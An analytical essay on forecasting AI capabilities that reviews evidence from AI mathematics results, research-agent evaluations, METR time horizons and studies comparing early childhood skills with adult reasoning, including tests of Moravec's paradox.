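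Defenders of the late view can still argue that formal proof has made much of research mathematics a closed domain. Mathematics has a verifier in Lean and law has no equivalent, so Narayanan's distinction would predict rapid progress in mathematics. This is a reasonable reply, but defenders concede a lot by making it. For decades people treated research mathematics as a leading example of adult-level thought, and few of them would have called it closed before machines got good at it. Forecasters who hold the late view should therefore say in advance which domains are open, because otherwise they could reconcile the view with any result.

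People may also have supplied much of the judgement about which problems to attempt. OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Knowing that a solution is within reach helps considerably. Two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the proof is weaker evidence of the model's originality.

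The model may have chosen some of the questions in the October release itself. Several mathematicians suggested this because some questions were so specific, or ran so counter to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked, according to Infobae. Even if the model did pose these questions, they weren't necessarily good ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his own field, and thought only seven were relevant.

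Mathematicians also want explanations they can build on. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes how a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, said in an email to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that mathematicians will perhaps spend more time setting directions, inventing definitions and judging which ideas are deep.

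The 372 groups amount to about 9% of the 4,000 problems posed, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI left out results it considered minor as well as failures. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That list would be very useful to forecasters, because it might show whether the model struggles with problems that need a new concept or just with problems that need a very long proof.

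### Two research questions in machine learning

Machine learning research is a better test of open-ended work because it has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review what the agents wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents can't find the answers online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same questions.

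One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it received before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for graphics processors, and full access to a computer and the web. The goal was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

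The reviewers scored the papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6. But the agents did the engineering well. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem by themselves. Nine of eleven collaborators had underestimated them, predicting that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also good and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

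Both agents had evidence that their work was going badly. They sent drafts to an AI reviewer that never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and its criticisms overlapped heavily with those of the human experts. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they never changed their basic approach. They finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

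Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that reliably recognises good research could serve as the missing verifier in training. But their data can't show that the reviewer can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The study also lacks a human comparison. The original authors took months, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so a good researcher with six days might have failed too. But lack of time doesn't seem to explain these failures, since the agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan to test newer models, and those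 results will matter more for current forecasts.

OpenAI's own measurements also show that agents can be useful without being independent. In September 2026, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). That figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. It would also help to know what the interventions were, since granting a permission is very different from pointing out that an experiment makes no sense.

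### METR's time horizon

Forecasters who want a single measure of how well AI handles long tasks usually turn to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, the length of task it is expected to complete at a stated success rate. Length is the time a human expert needs for the task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster.

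METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. The AI agent then tries each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and staff check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length, which we can write as:

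P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the same curve gives 0.8.

The 80% horizon is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

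| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10 |

From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by four minutes. The confidence intervals are so wide that this difference could easily be chance, though it would fit the late view's claim that reliability lags behind ability. METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the longer run.

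For work that nobody will check, even an 80% success rate is low. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that *b* is about 0.6. If the curve held at higher success rates, the model's horizon would be about five minutes at 95% and about 20 seconds at 99%. Neither figure should be taken literally. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

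The failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only with the mixed group. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks the agent always completes could give it only those tasks and get much higher reliability than the average success rate.

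METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks in a test, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%, and small changes in the data can change the estimate a lot. The upper limit of 60.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 already reflects this uncertainty. Metavert found no later update in METR's log when it read the data on 6 October, so this measure provides very little information about the strongest current models.

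Changing the set of tasks also changes the trend. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set, which raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. This shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. At that rate, horizons would grow from 16 hours in May 2026 to a working month (160 hours) around July 2027 and six working months around June 2028.

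Those dates apply only to the kind of task METR uses, and only at a 50% success rate. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole. The people METR times are also new to the task, so an employee who knows the project would often be faster.

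METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are mostly work that could be divided up in this way. They show that a model can do a great deal of difficult mathematics, but not that it can spend a year on one research programme in which each result changes what to try next.

### Paid remote work

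Freelance projects come closer to ordinary jobs because a client has to accept the result. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests agents on 240 such projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept what the agent delivers. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

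That score is too old to be much of a guide to the models of late 2026, since a low score can rise a long way in a year, as happened on FrontierMath. The test's design is more useful than the score because it checks whether the finished work is good enough to pay for, so an agent can't get credit for doing most of a project and delivering a file that won't open. But the projects come with a written brief, and someone else has already decided that the work is worth doing.

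### Telling a missing ability from a missing test

AI systems still haven't convincingly demonstrated some adult-level abilities. They have failed tests of some of these, and hardly anyone has run the right test for the others.

| Ability | Closest evidence | A better test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing problems worth solving | The model may have posed some of OpenAI's October problems | Experts rate problems from people and models without knowing who proposed them |
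| Recognising that an approach has failed | Agents failed at this on both research questions | Newer models and human researchers get the same questions and budget |
| Inventing a concept that opens up a field | Proofs of long-open problems, in terms that people had already defined | Hassabis's test, with an exam as a control |
| Running one project for months | Tasks of about two working days | One system runs a real project, and the client judges the result |

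When a system fails, researchers can test which ability it lacks by having a person supply that ability, as they do when they steer a robot by remote control. In a shadow evaluation, an experienced scientist could read the agent's log once a day and answer only "continue" or "start again". If the agent's papers then became publishable, it had lacked judgement about when to give up, and its other research skills were good enough. Otherwise, the problem would be somewhere else, perhaps in how it designs experiments.

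A human comparison is just as important, because if capable people with the same time and information also fail, the test is too hard to show what machines in particular lack. Varying the agent software, the budget and the wording of the instructions also helps. If any of these changes greatly improves the results, the first test underestimated the model. Failures that persist through all of them, as most did for Kirgis and colleagues, probably reflect a real weakness.

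Reliability over months is harder to test because developers replace their models so quickly. By the time a model finishes a year-long project, forecasters will be asking about its successors. If a company switches to a better model halfway through, the result no longer shows what either model can do alone, though it may show what customers will get. Researchers could start with one-month projects, keep the model fixed, and record every human correction. They should also compare the first week with the last, because an agent that keeps repeating an error corrected in the first week may lack continual learning more than any specifically adult skill.

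## Testing whether adult reasoning depends on early skills

AI systems now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, yet many models can't reliably trace one line through a tangle of others. How much that weakness matters depends on whether adult reasoning requires early-childhood skills. If it does, missing early skills limit how well a system can reason, and a forecaster has to add the years needed to build those skills to the years needed for adult reasoning. If it doesn't, engineers can build the two separately, and a system that only does computer work may never need most of what a toddler can do.

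The dependence could also be partial. A lawyer needs the ability, learned in childhood, to work out what other people know, but probably not the ability to balance. An early skill may also help with adult reasoning without being necessary, in which case a machine that lacks the skill might make up for it with more data.

### Where concepts get their meaning

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the best-known argument that adult reasoning depends on early skills in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad concluded that at least some words must get their meaning from perceiving the things they name. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez extended the idea to mathematics in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000),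 arguing that people understand numbers in terms of collections of objects and sets in terms of containers. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, call text "a lossy compression of reality" that misses much of the world's physics, geometry and causality.

The reply is that people write about a world they can perceive, so their sentences preserve much of its structure. Abdou and colleagues tested this in 2021 by comparing how text-only models represent colour words with how similar the colours look to people. The two matched to a significant degree. In related experiments, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept image training fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores rose on every group of visual tests, so the text apparently contained information that helped with pictures.

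Harnad's argument is convincing about what it takes to know which animal the word "horse" refers to, but less so about what it takes to reason well with the word. Text can leave out much of reality and still include everything a mathematician needs. A proof in Lean is an extreme case, because a program with no senses can check every step, though finding the proof may still take spatial intuition.

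### What blind adults know about colour

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* recounts Aristotle's view that people can't think without mental images. People blind from birth are a natural test of this idea. According to *Consensus Paper*, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. Since nobody can touch or hear a colour, they must have learned this through language.

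In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) examined how well blind adults understand colour. The blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. The blind adults knew fewer of the facts but had much the same theory of why things have the colours they do.

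An earlier experiment suggests how blind people might learn what things look like. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth and 55 sighted adults to sort and rank animals by appearance. The groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture but not about colour. Sighted people found colour easiest to describe, so the blind adults probably hadn't just memorised descriptions. They seemed to infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was, for example by giving bats the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

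Some associations do weaken without sight. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early also judge red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

Blindness doesn't rule out advanced mathematics either. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight at about the age of one and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. He calculated with pins on a board, which he read with his fingers. Blind people still learn about shape and space by touching things and moving around, and they have a human brain, perhaps with Spelke's core knowledge built in. Even Helen Keller, Turing's example, had touch and about nineteen months of sight and hearing. These cases show that adult reasoning doesn't require vision, but they can't show what a learner with no senses could do.

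### Children who can't crawl or walk

Piaget thought that infants build their first understanding of the world through their own actions. If adult thought requires that stage, children who can barely move should have serious trouble reasoning later. Spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, allows a rough test. Children with type 1 never sit without support, and without treatment most die within two years. Children with type 2 can usually sit but can't crawl or walk.

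*Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* reviews 23 studies and finds that general intellect is mostly normal, especially in type 2 and the milder type 3. It also finds frequent weaknesses in processing speed, language development and executive functioning, such as planning and self-control. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* describes an Italian study in which 81% of the children with type 1 had normal comprehension at eight months. Eight-month-olds understand very few words, though, so this is weak evidence about later reasoning.

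Type 2 spinal muscular atrophy is more informative about spatial cognition, because children with it can see and use their hands but have never moved around by themselves. *Spatial cognition in young children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Rivière and Lécuyer, 2002) reported that these children found hidden objects about as well as healthy children.

Not every case fits this pattern. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with cognitive impairments. The cause is hard to establish because the disease may affect the brain directly, and many tests for young children require pointing or handling objects. Cerebral palsy is an even worse test because the brain damage that limits a child's movement may also limit language.

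So children don't seem to need crawling or walking to develop language and normal intelligence. Children who can't crawl or walk still move their eyes, hear explanations and watch other people handle objects. The results make it more plausible that AI researchers can leave out a walking body, but they are much weaker evidence for leaving out perception.

### Strong reasoning with weak vision

A dissociation occurs when a person or system is strong in one ability and weak in another. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 15% on BabyVision, a test of early visual skills, without using code. Yet its 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks is about 12 hours, meaning it is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Software work of that length therefore doesn't require the early visual skills that BabyVision tests.

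Adult-level reasoning may still require other things a child has. A model can learn from text that a cup falls when nobody holds it up, then fail a visual test because it can't make out the cup. Its weakness would be in getting information from the picture, and it might still have the early knowledge that reasoning needs. Doing well on some reasoning tasks without an early skill also doesn't show that harder work can be done without it. Someone could do well at geometry exercises without much spatial imagination, then need it to invent a new kind of geometry.

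Li and colleagues examined whether later abilities depend on earlier ones across the 230 models they tested. If they do, models that score higher on the early abilities should also score higher on the later ones. But scores on object permanence, continuity and spatial understanding correlated only weakly with scores on most of the later abilities. Li and colleagues infer that models lack the scaffolding by which people build later abilities on earlier ones.

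Li and colleagues also found that most of the 12 core abilities predicted scores on most of 26 public benchmarks, and they treat this as support for the idea that advanced reasoning needs core knowledge. Neither result is strong evidence either way. Newer and better trained models improve at almost everything, so scores would rise together even if no ability depended on another. Noisy tests can also produce weak correlations. In addition, some of the "late" abilities appear early in children. Tool use, for example, is in the last stage, although it grows rapidly in a child's second year. GPT-4o scored 97% on tool use but only 43% on taking another person's visual perspective, while people scored 92% on both.

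### From games to mathematics

Training experiments are more useful than correlations because researchers can change one skill and see what happens to another. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two simple games. In Snake, the model had to pick the best and worst next moves for a snake looking for apples on a 10 × 10 board. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90° or 180°. It received a reward for correct answers and saw no mathematics problems during this training.

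After the model trained on both games, its average on three visual mathematics tests rose from 47.7% to 50.6%, and its geometry average rose from 44.8% to 57.1%. A version of the same model that another team had trained on mathematics scored slightly lower on the mathematics tests, at 50.1%. Xie and colleagues then varied the training on Snake to find out where the gains came from. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

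| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Arithmetic about 3D scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Snake, described only in words | 48.5 | 50.3 | 80.1 |
| Snake, without hints on how to reason | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Snake, with random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Snake, by copying correct answers | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

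The random labels are a good control because they show that most of the gain came from learning to play well. But a model that never saw the board got about 80% of the average gain across the three columns. It read the positions as coordinates, so it was practising planning and simple arithmetic more than vision. Without the hints, which GPT-4o wrote, the mathematics score rose by only 0.3 points. One hint told the model to find the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid.

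The experiment therefore shows that practicing one kind of step-by-step reasoning can improve another, but it does not show that mathematics depends on skills that toddlers have. Later work fits this reading. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model improved on hard mathematics after further training only on logic puzzles, but those puzzles are too hard for most six-year-olds.

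Training on something closer to an early skill has transferred much less. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) trained models on causal reasoning and intuitive physics, including judgements about towers of blocks. The models improved at the tasks they had practised but not at other kinds of task. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues let models act in a simulated world and learn from the results, as a child would. These models didn't reliably do better even on related physical tasks. Neither result is evidence that adult reasoning doesn't depend on early skills, because a model that has learned only to pass one test about blocks hasn't acquired the early skill that mathematics might need.

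### From pictures to reasoning in words

A better approach is to give a model visual experience while it learns everything else. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models from scratch at each of six sizes, using 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of pictures with accompanying text. One model in each pair received the pictures. The other received the same words in the same order, with a blank token replacing each piece of a picture. They then tested the models using text alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest pair.

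| Test, in words only | Trained with pictures | Trained with blanks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average for spatial reasoning | 44.3 | 39.9 |
| Planning how to build a tower of blocks | 27.6 | 21.0 |
| The same, with 5 to 12 blocks | 16.6 | 13.0 |

Pictures seem to have helped the model keep track of where things are, even when it had only a description. This is some of the best evidence that an early skill can contribute to reasoning in words, but the contribution is small. Without any pictures, the spatial average rose by about 25 points from the smallest model to the largest. Pictures added 4 points. The advantage didn't grow steadily with size, since it was only about 1 point in the two next-largest pairs. Averages over 15 general language tests were nearly the same with and without pictures. Wu and colleagues list coding, commonsense and general understanding as the areas where pictures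 helped, but not mathematics.

Tong and colleagues also found that adding visual data had little effect on language. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of video and other visual data. With plain video, the second model predicted ordinary web text about as well as the first, or slightly better. But it also used more compute, because it trained on twice as many tokens.

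Even a real improvement from training on images may have nothing to do with learning about the world. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a model that learned to generate plain coloured rectangles alongside its text became better at predicting text than one trained on the text alone. Random visual noise helped almost as much, while photographs and video made text prediction slightly worse. Plain rectangles contain no information about real objects, so an experiment needs a control with meaningless images before anyone can attribute an improvement to what the pictures show.

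### From language to robots

Training on language and pictures might also help robots with early skills. Physical Intelligence tested this by removing web data, such as captions and questions about images, from the training of its robot model. *π0.5* (2025) reports no statistically significant difference across four household tasks in mock homes, but the robot became significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects. With ten trials per task, the household test could have missed a large effect. If each trial either passed or failed and half succeeded, a difference of up to about 22 percentage points between two sets of 40 trials would not be statistically significant.

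Ordinary video may help more with finding the way around new places. In *VLingNav* (2026), adding it to a robot model's navigation training raised the model's main score for finding a named kind of object from 43.1 to 50.1, and its score for reaching a place shown in a photograph from 50.2 to 60.8. Its score for following a moving target rose by only about a point.

Much of the benefit may come from knowing what words refer to. *OneTwoVLA* (2025) describes a test that could check this, using 5 objects from the robot's own training, 10 that appeared only in its picture-and-text data, and 5 that appeared in neither. If a robot can point to binoculars but can't pick them up, it has learned from the picture-and-text data what the word refers to but not how to grip the object. This would fit Physical Intelligence's finding that a model with no robot training completed none of the Robot Olympics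 tasks. But general AI models made at least as much progress as specialised robot models in the tests at 124 sites, so language training may also help with planning a task.

### An experiment with equal compute

The most informative experiment would train three models with the same architecture, basic text and total compute. The models would differ only in the rest of their training.

| Additional training | Reason for including it |
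| --- | --- |
| Video and practice at handling objects in a simulator | Gives the model a chance to learn early skills |
| The same material, scrambled so that it makes no physical sense | Shows whether the content matters |
| More text, including mathematics and code | Shows whether early-skill training is the best use of the compute |

*Play to Generalize* did not compare its model with one trained on more text using the same amount of compute. *GlyphBench* (2026) includes a similar comparison on a small scale. It trains copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model separately on games, mathematics and code, then tests all three on the same reasoning problems.

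Before testing adult tasks, the researchers should check that the first model has learned early skills by testing it on new rooms, objects and physical events. Otherwise, a failure to improve at adult tasks would be very weak evidence about whether adult reasoning depends on those skills. The adult tasks should be unfamiliar, such as mathematics problems written after training and research questions whose answers nobody has published. Only some should involve the physical world, such as finding the fault in a laboratory apparatus from a written description. All three models should receive the tasks in words, so that the first does not benefit from being better at reading pictures.

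The models must also be large enough to answer some of the research questions. The largest model that Wu and colleagues trained with pictures solved only 26% of the problems on a standard test of competition mathematics. At that level, all three models would probably fail every research question, so the experiment would not show whether adult reasoning depends on early skills.

The researchers would need to repeat the training several times from different random starting points, which Wu and colleagues didn't do. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) shows how much results can vary between repetitions. Adding pictures to a small model raised its grammar score by 2.23, 0.28 and 3.04 points in three repetitions. The average is 1.85, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.67 to 5.37, so the true effect could be zero. With the same spread, eight repetitions would narrow the interval to about 1.2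 points either side of the average.

Running the experiment at several scales would help show whether adult reasoning requires early skills or only benefits from them. If the models without early skills stopped improving at adult tasks while the first model kept getting better, forecasters should add the years needed for early skills to the years needed for adult reasoning. If the text model caught up with more training, early experience would only reduce the amount of data needed. If the first model learned the early skills and still did no better on adult tasks, forecasters could treat the two kinds of progress as separate, at least for the tasks tested.

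## Comparing early and late abilities on one scale

A BabyVision score, a robot's success rate in an unfamiliar kitchen and a time horizon on software tasks have no common unit, so they can't show which ability is furthest behind. Comparing them requires measuring difficulty for people and for machines in the same way across many tasks. Moravec's paradox predicts that the harder a task is for people, the easier it will be for machines.

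### Narayanan's sampling objection

In January 2026, Narayanan objected in AI as Normal Technology that nobody has tested this prediction. He sorts tasks into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. AI researchers mostly discuss the two groups where people and machines differ. For example, playing football is a good test of progress because it is easy for people and hard for machines, while searching the web is a useful product because it is hard for people and easy for machines.

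Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, get little attention. Judging how bright an image is and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both, and programmers automate thousands of such tasks without notice. Reading an undeciphered ancient script is hard for both, so there is little progress to discuss.

Leaving these tasks out can create a correlation where none exists. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each group, and researchers discuss only 5 of the tasks that are easy for both people and machines and only 5 of those that are hard for both.

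| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | 25 exist, 5 discussed | 25 exist, 25 discussed |
| Hard for people | 25 exist, 25 discussed | 25 exist, 5 discussed |

With groups this symmetrical, the correlation is the number of tasks where people and machines agree, minus the number where they differ, divided by the total:

All 100 tasks: (50 − 50) / 100 = 0

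The 60 discussed tasks: (10 − 50) / 60 ≈ −0.67

The same could happen if the true correlation were positive. If people and machines agreed on 80 tasks out of 100, the correlation would be 0.6. But if researchers discussed only 4 of those 80 and all 20 disagreements, they would again get a correlation of (4 − 20) / 24, or −0.67. A list of famous examples therefore can't show whether the paradox is true.

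Narayanan's objection doesn't show that the paradox is false, because he hasn't sampled tasks himself. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that people remember the surprising cases and forget the rest. It concludes that how hard a task is for humans has little or no correlation with how hard it is for machines, but it gives too few examples to support that.

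One reader of AI as Normal Technology replied that nobody meant the paradox to cover every task. This is fair to Moravec, whose original comparison was much narrower. It also matters for the early view, which is about things people can do and so excludes tasks like reading an undeciphered script. If all 25 tasks that are hard for both people and machines were like that one, leaving them out would be reasonable, and the correlation for the other 75 would be −0.5. But the 25 also include things that some people do well and machines don't, such as leading a long research programme, and those have to stay. The correlation therefore depends heavily on which tasks are included.

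A reader of the essay on the availability heuristic objected that tasks differ in kind and each kind has its own scale. People can easily keep three symbols in mind but find thirty very hard, while for a computer of any given period, that whole range is usually either trivial or impossible. Within one kind of task, difficulty for people might still correlate almost perfectly with difficulty for machines. If the reader is right, the correlation should be positive within each kind of task, even if there is no consistent pattern across kinds.

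### How to run a fair test

Researchers would first have to define the population of tasks, for example everything a representative group of adults and children does in a month. Paid work alone wouldn't be enough, because it would leave out getting dressed and following a conversation at dinner. Researchers would then draw tasks at random, so that nobody could pick the interesting ones.

For each task, researchers would measure how hard it is for adults and the age at which children acquire it. These two measures can rank tasks differently. Reading a clock is easy for adults but usually takes schooling, while small children learn a first language easily and most adults find a second one hard. The early view is a claim about age, so a test that measured only adult difficulty would not address it.

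Finally, the researchers would test machines on the same tasks at a fixed date and report how success varies with age of acquisition among tasks that adults find similarly difficult. With 100 tasks, the correlation would be accurate to within about 0.2, and with 400, to within about 0.1. Even a strong correlation would only describe what machines can do on that date, so a forecaster would need to repeat the test to see how fast each kind of ability was improving.

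*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) partly makes this comparison for the US labour market. It breaks Moravec's paradox into four factors: how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much of the skill is tacit, and how much better the brain's algorithms are than AI's. Comparing each factor with how well AI systems perform in the same jobs would test this explanation, although it would leave out most of what toddlers do.

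### LEVANTE-bench

The closest to a fair test so far is *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026). It uses answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 (1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada). The six tasks are vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind, matrix reasoning (choosing the missing piece of a 3 × 3 pattern) and mental rotation. Twenty-two models that take both images and text received the same questions, at least ten times each, with the answer options shuffled.

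The children hadn't all answered the same questions, because the test gave harder ones to more able children. Tan and colleagues therefore used item response theory, in which each child has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty δ. Ignoring guessing, the chance of a right answer is e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)), so a child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. After fitting the model to the answers, the researchers can estimate how each child would have done on questions that child never saw.

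Across the six tasks, difficulty for the children correlated positively with difficulty for the models, and larger and more accurate models generally matched the children better. But even the commercial models matched the children less well than one random half of the children matched the other half. Tan and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the models' high scores on vocabulary and very low scores on mental rotation.

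In the rotation task, a child sees a shape and picks which of two others is the same shape turned round. The wrong one is a mirror image. Every model scored at about chance, which is 50%. Three models trained specially for spatial reasoning got 59%, but a model could get this score by favouring one answer position. Yet two of the commercial models answered every mathematics question in the analysis correctly.

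Within each task, the correlations were mostly positive but small. Children did relatively well at addition and badly at fractions and multiplication, whereas the models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. On several tasks, the smallest models' mistakes resembled those of less able children, who were often younger.

Six tasks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Even if they were a random sample, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. But the researchers chose tasks that suited the models and had a simple multiple-choice format, so Narayanan's objection applies here as well, though this selection leaves out physical tasks, where people and machines probably differ most.

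The set-up may also have held the models back. The researchers shrank every image to 512 × 512 pixels and limited answers, including any reasoning, to 2,048 tokens for commercial models and 1,024 for the rest. A model that reasons at length can use up 2,048 tokens before it answers. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, now have more capable successors. Specialised vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so the failure at this task isn't inherent to neural networks.

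The children's ages are the biggest limitation for the argument about early and late abilities. Most of the age range is above the age-six cutoff, and toddlers don't do fractions or matrix puzzles. The LEVANTE project plans to extend its tasks to children aged 2 to 5, which would make the same method much more useful here.

### Puzzles, office work and stories

Other comparisons also find that tasks that are harder for people are mostly harder for machines too. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how hard individual puzzles are for people and for three models within each of five puzzle families, including mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper.

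| Pair | Average correlation over five puzzle families |
| --- | --- |
| People and Claude | 0.72 |
| People and Gemini | 0.62 |
| People and GPT | 0.59 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.72 |
| GPT and Claude | 0.71 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.60 |

On average, the models agree with people about as well as they agree with one another, but there are some large differences. For Sudoku, the correlation between people and GPT was only 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.58.

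*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks in ordinary computer programs. It counts a task as hard for agents if five models earn less than 30% of the available credit on average. By this measure, 76.3% of the tasks rated hardest for people were hard for agents, as were 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Moravec's paradox would predict the opposite order. Still, many of the easy tasks were hard for agents, which the paper attributes to the demands of perceiving and interacting with the screen. The human ratings are predictions of difficulty, not measurements. METR similarly found that models fail more often at tasks that take people longer.

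*CogToM* (2026) finds something similar for stories about what people think and feel. On most kinds of question, the models' average accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answers. The main exception was "percept" questions, which in this field usually concern what another person can see or hear. The experts agreed on all of them, but the models averaged below 30%. The paper calls this an instance of Moravec's paradox.

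So the general version of the paradox, a negative correlation across all tasks, has little support in tasks done on a screen. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that machines mostly struggle where people do, with a cluster of exceptions in perception and spatial thinking. These exceptions are evidence for the early view, but they cover a small part of what a young child can do and don't seem to include common sense or language.

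### ARC-AGI, which is neither early nor late

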